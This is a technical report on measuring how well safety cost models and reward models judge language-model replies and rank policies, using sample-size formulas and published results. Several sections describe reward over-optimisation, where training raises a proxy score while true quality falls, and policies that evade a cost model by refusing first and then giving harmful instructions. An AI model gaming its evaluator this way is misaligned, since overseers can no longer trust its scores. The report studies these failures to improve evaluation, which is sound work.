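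### Flat scores behind a wide histogram

A wide histogram can also mislead, especially for a reward model, whose scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose the replies to one prompt score −5.1, −5.0 and −4.9, those to another score −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and those to a third score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. The standard deviation of all nine scores is 4.1, but within each prompt it is only 0.08. Nearly all the spread comes from differences between prompts, which a developer can't use to judge which reply to a prompt is better.

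The spread of scores within each prompt should therefore be calculated separately and compared with human verdicts on the same replies. Similar scores are correct if the replies are equally good. When the CogEvol team trained a slide-making model on prompts from a single source, the eight slides for each prompt received similar scores, the training signal almost vanished, and within 200 steps the model was performing worse than it had at the start. The team attributed this to the uniform style of the prompts, not to the judge. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B because it gave both harmless and harmful replies to the same prompt. A test set for an evaluator needs similar variety.

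Among unsafe replies, the most important differences are often in severity. PKU-SafeRLHF grades harm as minor, moderate or severe, so its labels can be used to check whether costs rise with severity. Suppose two cost models each produce costs that follow a bell curve within each grade, with a standard deviation of 2. If the first model's mean cost is 4.0 for minor harm and 4.1 for severe harm, it gives a randomly chosen severe reply a higher cost than a randomly chosen minor one only 51 percent of the time. If the second model's means are 2 and 6, it does so 92 percent of the time. Both models could flag nearly every unsafe reply, so sensitivity alone might not distinguish them.

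Sensitivity calculated separately for each harm grade shows whether the model misses minor harm more often than severe harm. Ranking accuracy on pairs with the same grade shows whether it detects differences in severity too small to change the grade.

A cost model trained only on safe and unsafe labels may be flat in this sense even if it classifies replies very well. Pandit and colleagues suggest using their classifier's output as a score, with values closer to 0 meaning safer replies. But the output estimates how likely people are to call a reply unsafe, not how much damage it could do. A list of swear words that plainly breaks a developer's rule might score 0.99, while a vague hint about making a weapon might score 0.60. Severity labels let a developer detect this problem and report severe harm separately, but they don't change the existing cost model or settle disagreements about which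 harm is worse.

### Why average cost is a poor summary

Suppose the sign of every cost matches the human label. Policy A's replies are 5 percent unsafe, and the unsafe ones have a cost of +5 while the rest have a cost of −5. Policy B's replies are 10 percent unsafe, and those also have a cost of +5, but its safe replies have a cost of −10.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 5% | 10% |
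| Average cost | −4.5 | −8.5 |
| Average of σ(C) | 0.056 | 0.099 |
| Average of max(C, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

B again has the lower average cost, even though it gives unsafe replies more often. Its extra unsafe replies raise the average by only 0.5, while its safe replies score −10 instead of −5, which lowers the average by 4.5. People may see no difference between a safe reply at −5 and one at −10, since both could be ordinary refusals.

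The last two rows rank the policies correctly because they compress the scores of safe replies, so moving a safe reply further below zero changes the average little or not at all. The average of σ(C) estimates the harm rate if the probabilities are calibrated. The average of max(C, 0) counts every safe reply as zero and every unsafe one in proportion to its cost, which makes sense only if higher costs mean more severe harm. Pandit and colleagues choose the best of ten replies using a similar penalty for each reply, which is zero below a threshold and grows above it.

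The same weakness affects training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns of "safety compensation" when a constraint applies only to expected cost. Chittepu and colleagues describe two later methods that move away from this constraint. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces it with a probabilistic guarantee, and RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of costs. In the simplest such comparison, one policy counts as safer than another only if it has no larger share of replies above any given cost. Neither policy A nor policy B passes this test against the other, because B has more replies above zero and A has more above −7. A developer then has to decide which part of the distribution matters, and for safety that is usually the part above the threshold.

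### When more spread helps

Li and colleagues found evidence against dealing with bunched scores by choosing the evaluator with the widest spread. They worked with a reward model that scores each reply separately on several safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They selected ten rules and had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate the replies in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule, from 0 to 1. For every rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings and the share of pairs in which the reply that people preferred had the higher rating.

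Rules with higher entropy predicted human preferences less well. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used a smaller rating model and reported correlations of −0.94 with ten rules and −0.89 with twenty on the full HH-RLHF data. The pattern is consistent, but each correlation is based on very few rules. If the ten rules were a random sample, the 95 percent interval for −0.84 would run from about −0.45 to −0.96.

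The researchers used the finding to weight the rules. If H_k is the entropy of rule k, its weight is

w_k = e^(−H_k/2) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/2)

A rule whose entropy is 2 higher than another's therefore gets 37 percent as much weight. This weighting raised accuracy on the RewardBench safety tasks from 85.5 percent with equal weights to 88.5 percent. Most of the gain came from one task, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 percent.

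Low entropy can't be the reason for good predictions, because a rule that gave every reply the same rating would have zero entropy and could never identify the better one. A rule could also have both maximum entropy and perfect accuracy if it used ten ratings equally often and always gave the preferred reply the higher one. Li and colleagues offer a proof that training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight, but the proof is circular because they assume that such rules rate preferred replies no higher than rejected ones.

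The finding fits with the advice to look for spread once the entropy of the scores is split into two parts:

entropy of scores = information about the labels + entropy that remains when the labels are known

In the ENCORE data, the high-entropy rules probably had more of the second part, which can be noise. The Safe RLHF cost model in the test above had too little entropy for its verdicts to carry much information. Spread is useful only when it follows human judgements, so a developer who widens the scores has to measure their agreement with those judgements again.

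The CogEvol team used a model to judge educational web pages on a five-point scale. For 500 pages from one model, the judge's average score for scientific correctness was 4.88, and 91 percent of the pages received full marks. The team then rewrote the judge's instructions to describe a page at each level. For the same pages, the average fell to 3.54, and only 3 percent received full marks.

The team then checked the judge against human ratings of 128 pages. With the new instructions, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking rose from 0.672 to 0.741. Lowering every score by the same amount would not have changed this correlation, so the new instructions must have reordered the pages or separated pages that had tied. The evidence is limited because the pages came from only eight prompts. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate instructions,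 so the gain may be smaller on new pages.

Rewriting the judge's instructions works only if the judge has the relevant information. An earlier CogEvol judge scored educational games from screenshots, without playing them. Its game-quality scores fell by 9.7 points after one training run. When the team added a program that operated the controls, the measured fall was 36 points. The Safe RLHF models have a similar limit because Dai and colleagues trained them on single exchanges, which don't cover harm that builds up over several turns.

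Safe RLHF cost models don't follow written instructions, so a developer who finds flat raw scores usually has to retrain or replace the model. The new training data should include examples of the distinctions the old model missed, such as pairs of unsafe replies that differ in severity. Retraining can't make up for labels that are mostly noise, and the developer needs separate labels to test the retrained model. Retraining also changes the scale, so old and new scores aren't comparable. CogEvol rescored every earlier model whenever it changed its scoring method, before comparing results. Developers who expect to replace a cost model should therefore keep the replies and their human labels, not just the scores.

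## Testing whether the evaluator can tell policies apart

A developer who compares two policies wants to know which has the lower harm rate, the share of its replies that people would label unsafe. A cost model provides only the share of replies it flags. The policy with the smaller flagged share is the safer one if the cost model makes errors at the same rates on both policies, but it may not be if the error rates differ.

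### How errors shrink a difference

Suppose a policy has a harm rate of h. The cost model flags a share of its unsafe replies equal to the sensitivity, Se, and a share of its safe replies equal to one minus the specificity, Sp. The total share of flagged replies is

f = h × Se + (1 − h) × (1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + J × h

where J = Se + Sp − 1. If Se and Sp are the same for policies A and B, subtracting one flagged share from the other gives

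f_A − f_B = J × (h_A − h_B)

False alarms add 1 − Sp to both policies' shares, so they cancel in the difference. A cost model with many false alarms therefore still ranks the policies correctly on average, as long as J is positive. But it shrinks the measured difference between them, so detecting that difference takes more prompts.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, with separate prompts for each policy and one reply per prompt, each policy needs

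n = 7.85 × [ f_A(1 − f_A) + f_B(1 − f_B) ] / (f_A − f_B)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The table applies this to policies with harm rates of 10 and 5 percent. The error rates of the two cost models come from the test on 1,000 labelled replies described under "Measuring agreement with human verdicts".

| Source of the verdicts | J | Flagged, policy A | Flagged, policy B | Prompts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
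| Perfect labels | 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | about 430 |
| CS-RLHF cost model (sensitivity 98.5%, specificity 95.3%) | 0.94 | 14.1% | 9.4% | about 740 |
| Safe RLHF cost model (sensitivity 100%, specificity 9.4%) | 0.09 | 91.5% | 91.0% | about 56,000 |

The number of prompts needed is roughly proportional to 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. The Safe RLHF cost model caught every unsafe reply in that test, but it shrinks a 5-point difference between policies to less than half a point, so detecting that difference would take about 130 times as many prompts as with perfect labels.

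### Giving both policies the same prompts

Two policies often fail on the same prompts. Suppose policies A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts. A gives 100 unsafe replies and B gives 50, including 40 prompts where both replies are unsafe. The comparison depends on the 70 prompts where only one reply is unsafe, 60 from A and 10 from B, because prompts where both replies get the same verdict don't help separate the policies. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired verdicts, uses only the counts of 60 and 10.

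If d is the share of prompts on which the two verdicts differ and δ is the difference between the flagged shares, the number of prompts needed is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.07 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 210 prompts instead of 430 for each policy, because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise.

Pairing helps less when the cost model is inaccurate, unless its errors on the two policies fall on the same prompts. If the CS-RLHF cost model's errors on the two policies were independent, pairing would reduce the number of prompts required from 740 to about 520. Under the same assumption, the Safe RLHF cost model would still require about 56,000, because nearly all the differences between its classifications of the two policies' responses would come from unrelated false alarms.

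If the false alarms instead depend entirely on the prompt, for example because the cost model reacts to a word in the user's question, the model would flag both replies to such a prompt, and the prompt would drop out of the comparison. The test would then require only about 2,300 prompts for the Safe RLHF cost model. Real cost models probably fall between these extremes. A developer can estimate d from a pilot run on a few hundred prompts and use it to calculate the size of the full test.

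### When unequal error rates reverse the ranking

The relation between J and the measured difference fails if the cost model's error rates differ between policies. In an invented example, policies A and B each give 1,000 replies. Policy A often opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful information, so the cost model misses many of its unsafe replies. Policy B's safe replies contain many alarming words because they explain the dangers of what the user asks about.

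| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 100 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 96% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Unsafe replies flagged | 60 | 48 |
| Safe replies flagged | 27 | 76 |
| Total flagged | 87 | 124 |

Policy A is twice as harmful, but the cost model flags fewer of its replies. The 3.7-point difference is statistically significant at this sample size (p ≈ 0.007). With 100 replies from each policy, a developer would probably have called the result inconclusive, whereas more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

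Much smaller differences in error rates can hide a real difference in safety. If the CS-RLHF cost model had the same sensitivity on both policies but false-alarm rates of 4.7 percent on policy A and 9.7 percent on policy B, it would flag equal shares of their replies, even with harm rates of 10 percent for A and 5 percent for B. When most replies are safe, a gap in false-alarm rates can hide a gap in harm rates of about the same size. For the Safe RLHF cost model, a false-alarm gap of half a point would be enough. Generating 56,000 replies for it would therefore be pointless unless its false-alarm rates on the two policies were almost identical.

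The human review by Pandit and colleagues provides evidence that error rates differ between policies. Their Safe RLHF cost model flagged 906 of 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF policy and 770 of 1,000 from the CS-RLHF policy, a gap of 13.6 points. If the model's error rates were the same for both policies, with a J of 0.094, the expected gap could not exceed 9.4 points, even if every reply from one policy were harmful and none from the other were.

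Judged against the human verdicts, this cost model's specificity was at most 12 percent on the Safe RLHF policy's replies and at least 23 percent on the CS-RLHF policy's, where it passed 217 of at most 944 safe replies. This difference alone would make the CS-RLHF policy look more than 10 points safer if both policies were equally safe. The cost model may still have ranked the policies correctly, but the gap between its scores is a poor measure of how much they differ in harm.

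### A test procedure

A developer can start with a comparison that should show no difference. One policy answers the same prompts twice, and the cost model scores the two sets of replies as if they came from different policies. The replies must be sampled at random. Dai and colleagues generated replies for their model-based plots by greedy search, which always picks the most probable next token. A second run would normally produce the same text, which would make the test uninformative.

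One such comparison can come out significant by chance, so it is better to run many. At the 5 percent level, about 5 of 100 should be significant, and a count well above 10 would point to a fault. For example, the margins of error may be too narrow because someone treated several replies to one prompt as independent, or the scores may have changed between runs because of a new template or software version.

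This test can't reveal unequal error rates because both sets of replies come from one policy, but a variation can. The developer instructs the policy to change its style but not its content, for instance by writing longer replies or adding a polite opening. People then label a sample to confirm that the harm rate has stayed about the same. If the share of flagged replies changes anyway, the cost model is reacting to style, and a comparison between policies with different styles could be wrong for the same reason.

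Reward models need a similar check at the level of single replies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test called Ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" that have several equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Good results on other tests don't guarantee a good result on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B scored 93.1 on the benchmark's safety questions but 67.7 on Ties, while a reward model that Malik and colleagues built from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored about 88 on both.

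The next test uses policies that human labellers have found to differ in safety. The differences should be about as large as those the developer expects to measure later. Successive checkpoints from one training run are useful because they often differ only slightly. Harm rates estimated from human labels also have a margin of error. Even if every label is correct, it takes a few hundred labelled replies from each policy to establish a difference between harm rates of 10 and 5 percent.

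Developers can also mix replies from two labelled policies to create smaller differences in harm rate. If one policy has a harm rate of 43 percent and the other 8.5 percent, a mixture that takes a random tenth of its replies from the more harmful policy has an expected harm rate of about 12 percent. A developer can check whether the cost model distinguishes this mixture from the safer policy. But the share of replies the cost model flags in a mixture always lies between its shares for the two original policies, so mixtures test only whether it can detect small differences. If the cost model ranks the original pair correctly, mixtures of that pair can't reveal that it would rank other policies in the wrong order.

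With several labelled policies, the developer can compare two rankings, one by human harm rate and one by flagged share. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well they agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / ( m(m² − 1) )

Here m is the number of policies, D is the difference between a policy's positions in the two rankings, and there are no ties. The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Swapping two neighbouring policies lowers it by the same amount whether they are nearly equal or very different. The developer should therefore also take every pair of policies that the human labels separate and count how many the cost model separates in the same direction, how many in the wrong direction, and how many it leaves unresolved. Separating a pair in the wrong direction is worse than leaving it unresolved, since a developer might then release the more harmful policy.

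A further check is to plot each policy's flagged share against its human harm rate. If error rates are equal across policies, the points should lie near a straight line with slope J and intercept 1 − Sp. The cost model has unusual error rates on any policy far from the line.

### The Beaver policies in 2023

The Safe RLHF project offers an early comparison of model scores with human judgements. The human-judged harm rate fell from 53.08 percent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 percent for Beaver-v3. The unified cost model's plots agree with this fall, and they show Alpaca-7B's costs split evenly above and below zero, which is close to its human-judged harm rate.

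Dai and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the policies' replies in pairs, and converted the win rates into Elo scores, a scale best known from chess. A lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of

1 / ( 1 + 10^(−D/400) )

| Beaver-v3 compared with Alpaca-7B | Elo lead, human judges | Implied win rate | Elo lead, GPT-4 | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 238 | 80% | 268 | 82% |
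| Helpfulness | 364 | 89% | 245 | 80% |

Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 evaluations almost consistent. The two nearly agree on harmlessness, but people saw a clearly larger gain in helpfulness than GPT-4 did. The shifts in cost and reward on the model-based plots fit both evaluations.

This agreement is a weak test of the cost model because the gap between the policies is so wide. If the Safe RLHF cost model with a specificity of 9.4 percent had the same error rates on both policies, it would flag 95.6 percent of Alpaca-7B's replies and 90.8 percent of Beaver-v3's. With about 430 prompts per policy, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. It would pass the test, although it would need 56,000 prompts to separate harm rates of 10 and 5 percent. A program that only counted refusals might also pass if the safer policy refused more often.

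Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 are harder to tell apart. According to Dai and colleagues, the policy was already safe enough by the third round that training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of increasing it. Developers often have to choose between two fairly safe versions like these, and the result for Alpaca-7B is little evidence that the evaluator can distinguish them.

### Four policies on JailbreakBench

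In a closer comparison, Pandit and colleagues trained four policies by combining two cost models with two ways of enforcing the safety limit, the adjustable multiplier from Safe RLHF and a fixed penalty of their own. Each policy answered 200 JailbreakBench prompts. The replies were labelled by people and by WildGuard, a public safety classifier not used to train the policies.

| Cost model used in training | Enforcement | Safe according to people | Safe according to WildGuard |
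|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 93.5% |

WildGuard ranked the policies in the same order as people did, and its figures are within 4 points of theirs. But the difference between the policies at 67.5 and 71.0 percent is too small to be reliable. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −5.5 to 12.5 points. Detecting a true difference of 3.5 points with 80 percent power would take about 2,700 prompts per policy, although pairing the verdicts by prompt could reduce that number. On another set of prompts, people also judged the policy trained with the CS-RLHF cost model and the adjustable multiplier safer, by 75.3 to 70.3 percent, so the order is probably right, but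 the JailbreakBench result alone doesn't establish it.

Four policies form six pairs. The human labels separate five of these pairs at the 95 percent level, and WildGuard separates the same five in the same direction. This is encouraging, but the six comparisons are not independent because they use only four harm rates. A random ranking of four policies would match the human ranking 1 time in 24, or 1 time in 12 if the order of the middle two is ignored.

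WildGuard also exaggerated the overall gap. The best policy was 34.5 points safer than the worst according to the human labels and 40.5 points safer according to WildGuard. If WildGuard's error rates were the same for every policy, the expected ratio of its gap to the human one would be J, which can't exceed 1, but here the ratio is 1.17. WildGuard flagged more replies than people did for the three less safe policies and fewer for the safest, which suggests that its error rates differed between policies. The excess could also be due to chance, since 6 points would be just within the usual margin of error if WildGuard and the human labels disagreed on a tenth of each policy's replies.

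### Agreement across 20 models

Comparisons among many models show more clearly that making accurate single judgements is different from ranking policies accurately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. The votes cover 20 models, so an evaluator can judge the same pairs of replies and produce its own ranking of the models.

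Frick and colleagues measured how many individual votes each evaluator matched and how closely its ranking of the 20 models followed the human ranking. They also compared the win rate for every pair of models, and checked whether the evaluator separated models with confidence and whether its confident verdicts were right. The four evaluators in the table are two reward models and two language models that received written instructions for judging replies.

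| Evaluator | Votes matched | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | 62.9% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001) with Arena-Hard instructions | 62.6% | 0.94 |

Gemini matched the fewest votes of the four but ranked the models best. The explanation resembles the relation between J and harm rates. If an evaluator matches each vote with the same probability a, whichever model won, a model with a human win rate of w receives a measured win rate of

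(1 − a) + (2a − 1) × w

The factor 2a − 1 replaces J. With a = 0.666, a win rate of 60 percent shrinks to about 53 percent, but the order of the models stays the same. Each model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so much of the random error averages out. Errors that consistently favour one model's style don't average out, so an evaluator that makes them can match more votes than another but rank the models worse.

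Frick and colleagues then tested which measures predicted a reward model's usefulness for training. They used nine reward models to pick preferred replies, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each one's picks with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Over six days, people on Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three unmodified ones. The share of votes a reward model had matched on the benchmark was the best predictor of how people rated the model trained with it. Rank correlation across the 20 models had almost no predictive value.

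Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy on individual pairs predicts better because it is a more detailed measure. It is also closer to the reward model's task in DPO, which is to compare one model's replies to the same prompt, not to rank different models. Rank correlation therefore still matters when choosing an evaluator to compare policies, because the ranking is then the result of interest.

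The evidence about training is also limited. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the later human ratings, but with only nine reward models the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. With the same number of models, a correlation of zero would have an interval from about −0.66 to 0.66. The four lowest-rated trained models were within 4 points of each other, and each rating had a margin of error of about 10 points, so part of the ranking being predicted was noise. Malik and colleagues later found that results after reinforcement learning can fall sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, even if the reward model does well on a benchmark.

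Frick and colleagues also removed conversations from the vote data if a moderation system flagged them as potentially harmful, so a reward model that ranks the 20 models well may still be poor at comparing their harm rates.

### How another reward model changes the ranking

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two reward models to score replies from 18 more recent language models. LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, had trained one on more than five million human preferences. The other was a smaller public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each reward model picked the reply people preferred, and how well its ranking of the language models correlated with LM Arena's public leaderboard.

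| Domain | Pairs matched, LM Arena model | Pairs matched, Skywork | Leaderboard correlation, LM Arena model | Leaderboard correlation, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Other specialist knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% | 0.87 | 0.25 |

In the last domain, Skywork's pair accuracy was only 6 points lower, a difference within sampling error for 200 pairs, but its ranking was far worse. Skywork was also about as accurate in mathematics as the LM Arena model was on other specialist knowledge, but its correlation with the leaderboard was 0.54, compared with 0.87 for the LM Arena model. A developer could not have predicted these differences in ranking from the pair accuracies alone. However, the LM Arena model probably has an advantage, because the same organisation collected the human preferences behind both its training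 data and the leaderboard.

Li and colleagues developed a method that estimates each model's ability from both reward scores and results on benchmarks with known correct answers. Including the benchmarks made the rankings depend much less on which of the two reward models was used. The two resulting rankings had correlations of 0.96 for coding, 0.99 for mathematics and 0.84 for other specialist knowledge.

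This stability doesn't make Skywork a better evaluator. The benchmarks largely determined the order, since the combined ranking that used Skywork's scores correlated at 0.96 or more with a ranking from the benchmarks alone. Adding Skywork's scores to the benchmarks raised agreement with the human leaderboard by at most 0.03 and lowered it by 0.04 on specialist knowledge. Adding the benchmarks to the LM Arena model's scores lowered agreement slightly for coding and specialist knowledge, and much more for mathematics (from 0.86 to 0.70). A stable combination of benchmarks and preference scores can still differ from what people would choose, because correct benchmark answers only partly match the replies people prefer.

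Everyday questions had no benchmark to stabilize the ranking, and the rankings from the two reward models had a correlation of only 0.25, so the order of the 18 models depended mostly on which reward model scored them. Yet this domain had the narrowest margins of error. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions 100 times, the median 95 percent interval for a model's position was only one rank wide. Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of questions, but the reward model stays the same, so its biases affect every resample.

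## Scoring policies the evaluator has not seen or has helped to train

A developer measures an evaluator's error rates on replies from particular policies, and those rates may not hold for a new policy that writes differently. The risk is greater if the developer used the evaluator to train the new policy, because training favours any reply that scores well, including replies that the evaluator misjudges. A cost model can therefore do well on a held-out set and still give a new policy a misleading score.

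### How a new policy changes the error rates

Suppose a cost model flags 98 percent of replies that give harmful instructions directly, but only 40 percent of replies that refuse first and then give the instructions. Its sensitivity depends on the mix:

sensitivity = 0.98 × (share that are direct) + 0.40 × (share that refuse first)

If 90 percent of the unsafe replies in the held-out set are direct, the cost model's sensitivity is 92 percent. If only 30 percent of a new policy's unsafe replies are direct, the same model's sensitivity falls to 57 percent. A developer with labels for both kinds of reply can predict this fall by reweighting the sensitivity for each kind. Reweighting doesn't help if the new policy produces a kind of harm that the held-out set lacks.

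The results of Pandit and colleagues suggest a large fall of this sort. Their CS-RLHF cost model caught 98.5 percent of the unsafe replies in the Safe-RLHF test split. They used a version trained on their own data to score 1,000 new replies from the Safe RLHF policy. It flagged 214 and passed 72 that people judged unsafe, so it caught at most 75 percent of the unsafe replies (214 of 286, if every flagged reply was unsafe). On the CS-RLHF policy's replies, it flagged 102 and missed 56, so it caught at most 65 percent.

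Different training data and human reviewers could explain part of the fall. The lower figure belongs to the policy trained with this cost model, where one would expect more missed harm. But both figures are upper limits, so they don't prove that the cost model missed a larger share of that policy's unsafe replies.

### How optimisation selects the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose a system generates replies to a prompt until the cost model passes one, and shows the user only that reply. The cost model would give this system a harm rate of zero. Its sensitivity on the replies shown is also zero, because every unsafe one is a reply it missed. If a share h of the policy's replies to the prompt is unsafe, the probability that the user sees an unsafe reply is

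h(1 − Se) / [ h(1 − Se) + (1 − h) × Sp ]

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity before selection. With h at 10 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the result is 0.2 percent for a sensitivity of 98 percent and 4.5 percent for a sensitivity of 60 percent. The cost model's own report is zero in both cases.

Training has a similar but more gradual effect because it makes high-scoring replies more likely. Reward over-optimisation occurs when further training or selection raises a learned score while lowering the quality that the score should measure. Researchers had often seen this before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

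### The proxy and gold experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people because human labels would have been too expensive for these measurements. They took 100,000 pairs of replies and labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the preferred reply. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons. They optimised a policy against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

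The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. A developer who saw only the proxy score would not have noticed the decline.

The researchers fitted curves to the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and optimised policies. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of replies have changed. The curves are

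best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β means a faster decline. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is lost at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. That increase in n raises d, the square root of the KL divergence, only from 2.4 to 3.2, because the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.

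Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the quality of replies and the proxy's error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 10 replies would on average have a score 2.2 above the mean and a quality 1.1 above the mean. For the highest-scoring of 100, the figures would be 3.5 and 1.8. Quality would rise less than the score, but it would keep rising.

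Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after the extra length had stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well. A penalty for moving away from the original policy helped no more than stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

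Fresh labels should also help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a final gold score higher by βd log k. For three rounds, as in Safe RLHF, the gain is 1.1βd. This prediction, which Gao and colleagues didn't test, assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

Their experiments also used a gold model instead of human judges. It shared the GPT-3 architecture with the proxies, and the researchers warn that results with people could differ because reward models resemble one another. The experiments don't cover mistakes in human labels or policies that can deliberately deceive a reward model.

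*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar design with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varies the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and reports that a curve based on √(log M) fits the results well. Over that 500-fold range, √(log M) grows by only 40 percent, so each further improvement takes many more comparisons.

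### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on individual pairs best predicted how people rated the policy trained with it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) later studied generative reward models, which are language models that compare two replies and write a verdict instead of giving each reply a number. They found that the more accurate reward model often trained the worse policy.

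The task was creative writing. The gold judge was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to choose the story with more votes, which it did in 79 percent of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 22,000 other pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

"Answer-Only" proxies gave only a verdict and learned by imitating the gold labels. "Thinking" proxies wrote their reasoning before the verdict and learned by reinforcement learning. Each proxy then trained a policy through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the proxy's verdicts on them.

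The Thinking proxies were more accurate than the Answer-Only proxies on fixed pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the Answer-Only proxy reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The Answer-Only proxies' average lead over all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a 67 percent win rate. In five of the eight, the 95 percent interval for the lead was entirely above zero. These intervals don't include variation between repeated training runs.

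Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between versions of the same judge. A Thinking proxy with 4 billion parameters reached 79.2 percent accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3 percent after 300, but the gold judge scored the policy trained with the earlier version higher.

One run shows over-optimisation clearly. The policy and its Thinking proxy both had 4 billion parameters.

| | Rating from the training judge | Rating from the gold judge |
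|---|---|---|
| Policy at step 320 | 1,808 | 803 |
| Policy at step 460 | 1,972 | 501 |
| Implied win rate of the later policy over the earlier one | 72% | 15% |

The gold rating had been 577 only ten steps before the end, so some of the final drop may be noise. Even so, the two judges rank the policies in opposite orders, and the judge used for training ranks the later one higher.

Frick and colleagues may have got a different result because of the training method. Their reward models chose from a fixed set of replies, whereas the proxies here judged stories from a policy that kept changing. The domains and types of reward model also differed. Because the Answer-Only and Thinking proxies learned by different methods, the experiment doesn't show that writing out the reasoning caused the worse results.

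### Policy ratings are not agreement on replies

Raychev and colleagues warn against treating similar Elo ratings from two judges as agreement. Each judge's ratings have their own scale, so 1,000 from one doesn't mean the same as 1,000 from the other. Even if both judges rate two policies as equal, they may disagree on every prompt about which reply is better. If one judge prefers policy A on the first 50 prompts and policy B on the next 50, and the other makes the opposite choices, both give each policy a win rate of 50 percent.

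Measuring agreement requires both judges' verdicts on the same replies. Raychev and colleagues couldn't calculate it reliably because their stored verdicts lacked identifiers for the prompts and replies. Developers should save these identifiers with every score.

The gold judge may also have favoured the Answer-Only policies because it was itself an Answer-Only model from the Qwen3 family. The researchers had a larger Qwen3 model compare the policies from two of the eight settings at their peak gold ratings. It preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 42 to 63 percent. The gold ratings for these settings imply about 60 wins. This suggests that the gold judge exaggerated the difference, though it doesn't settle which policies are better.

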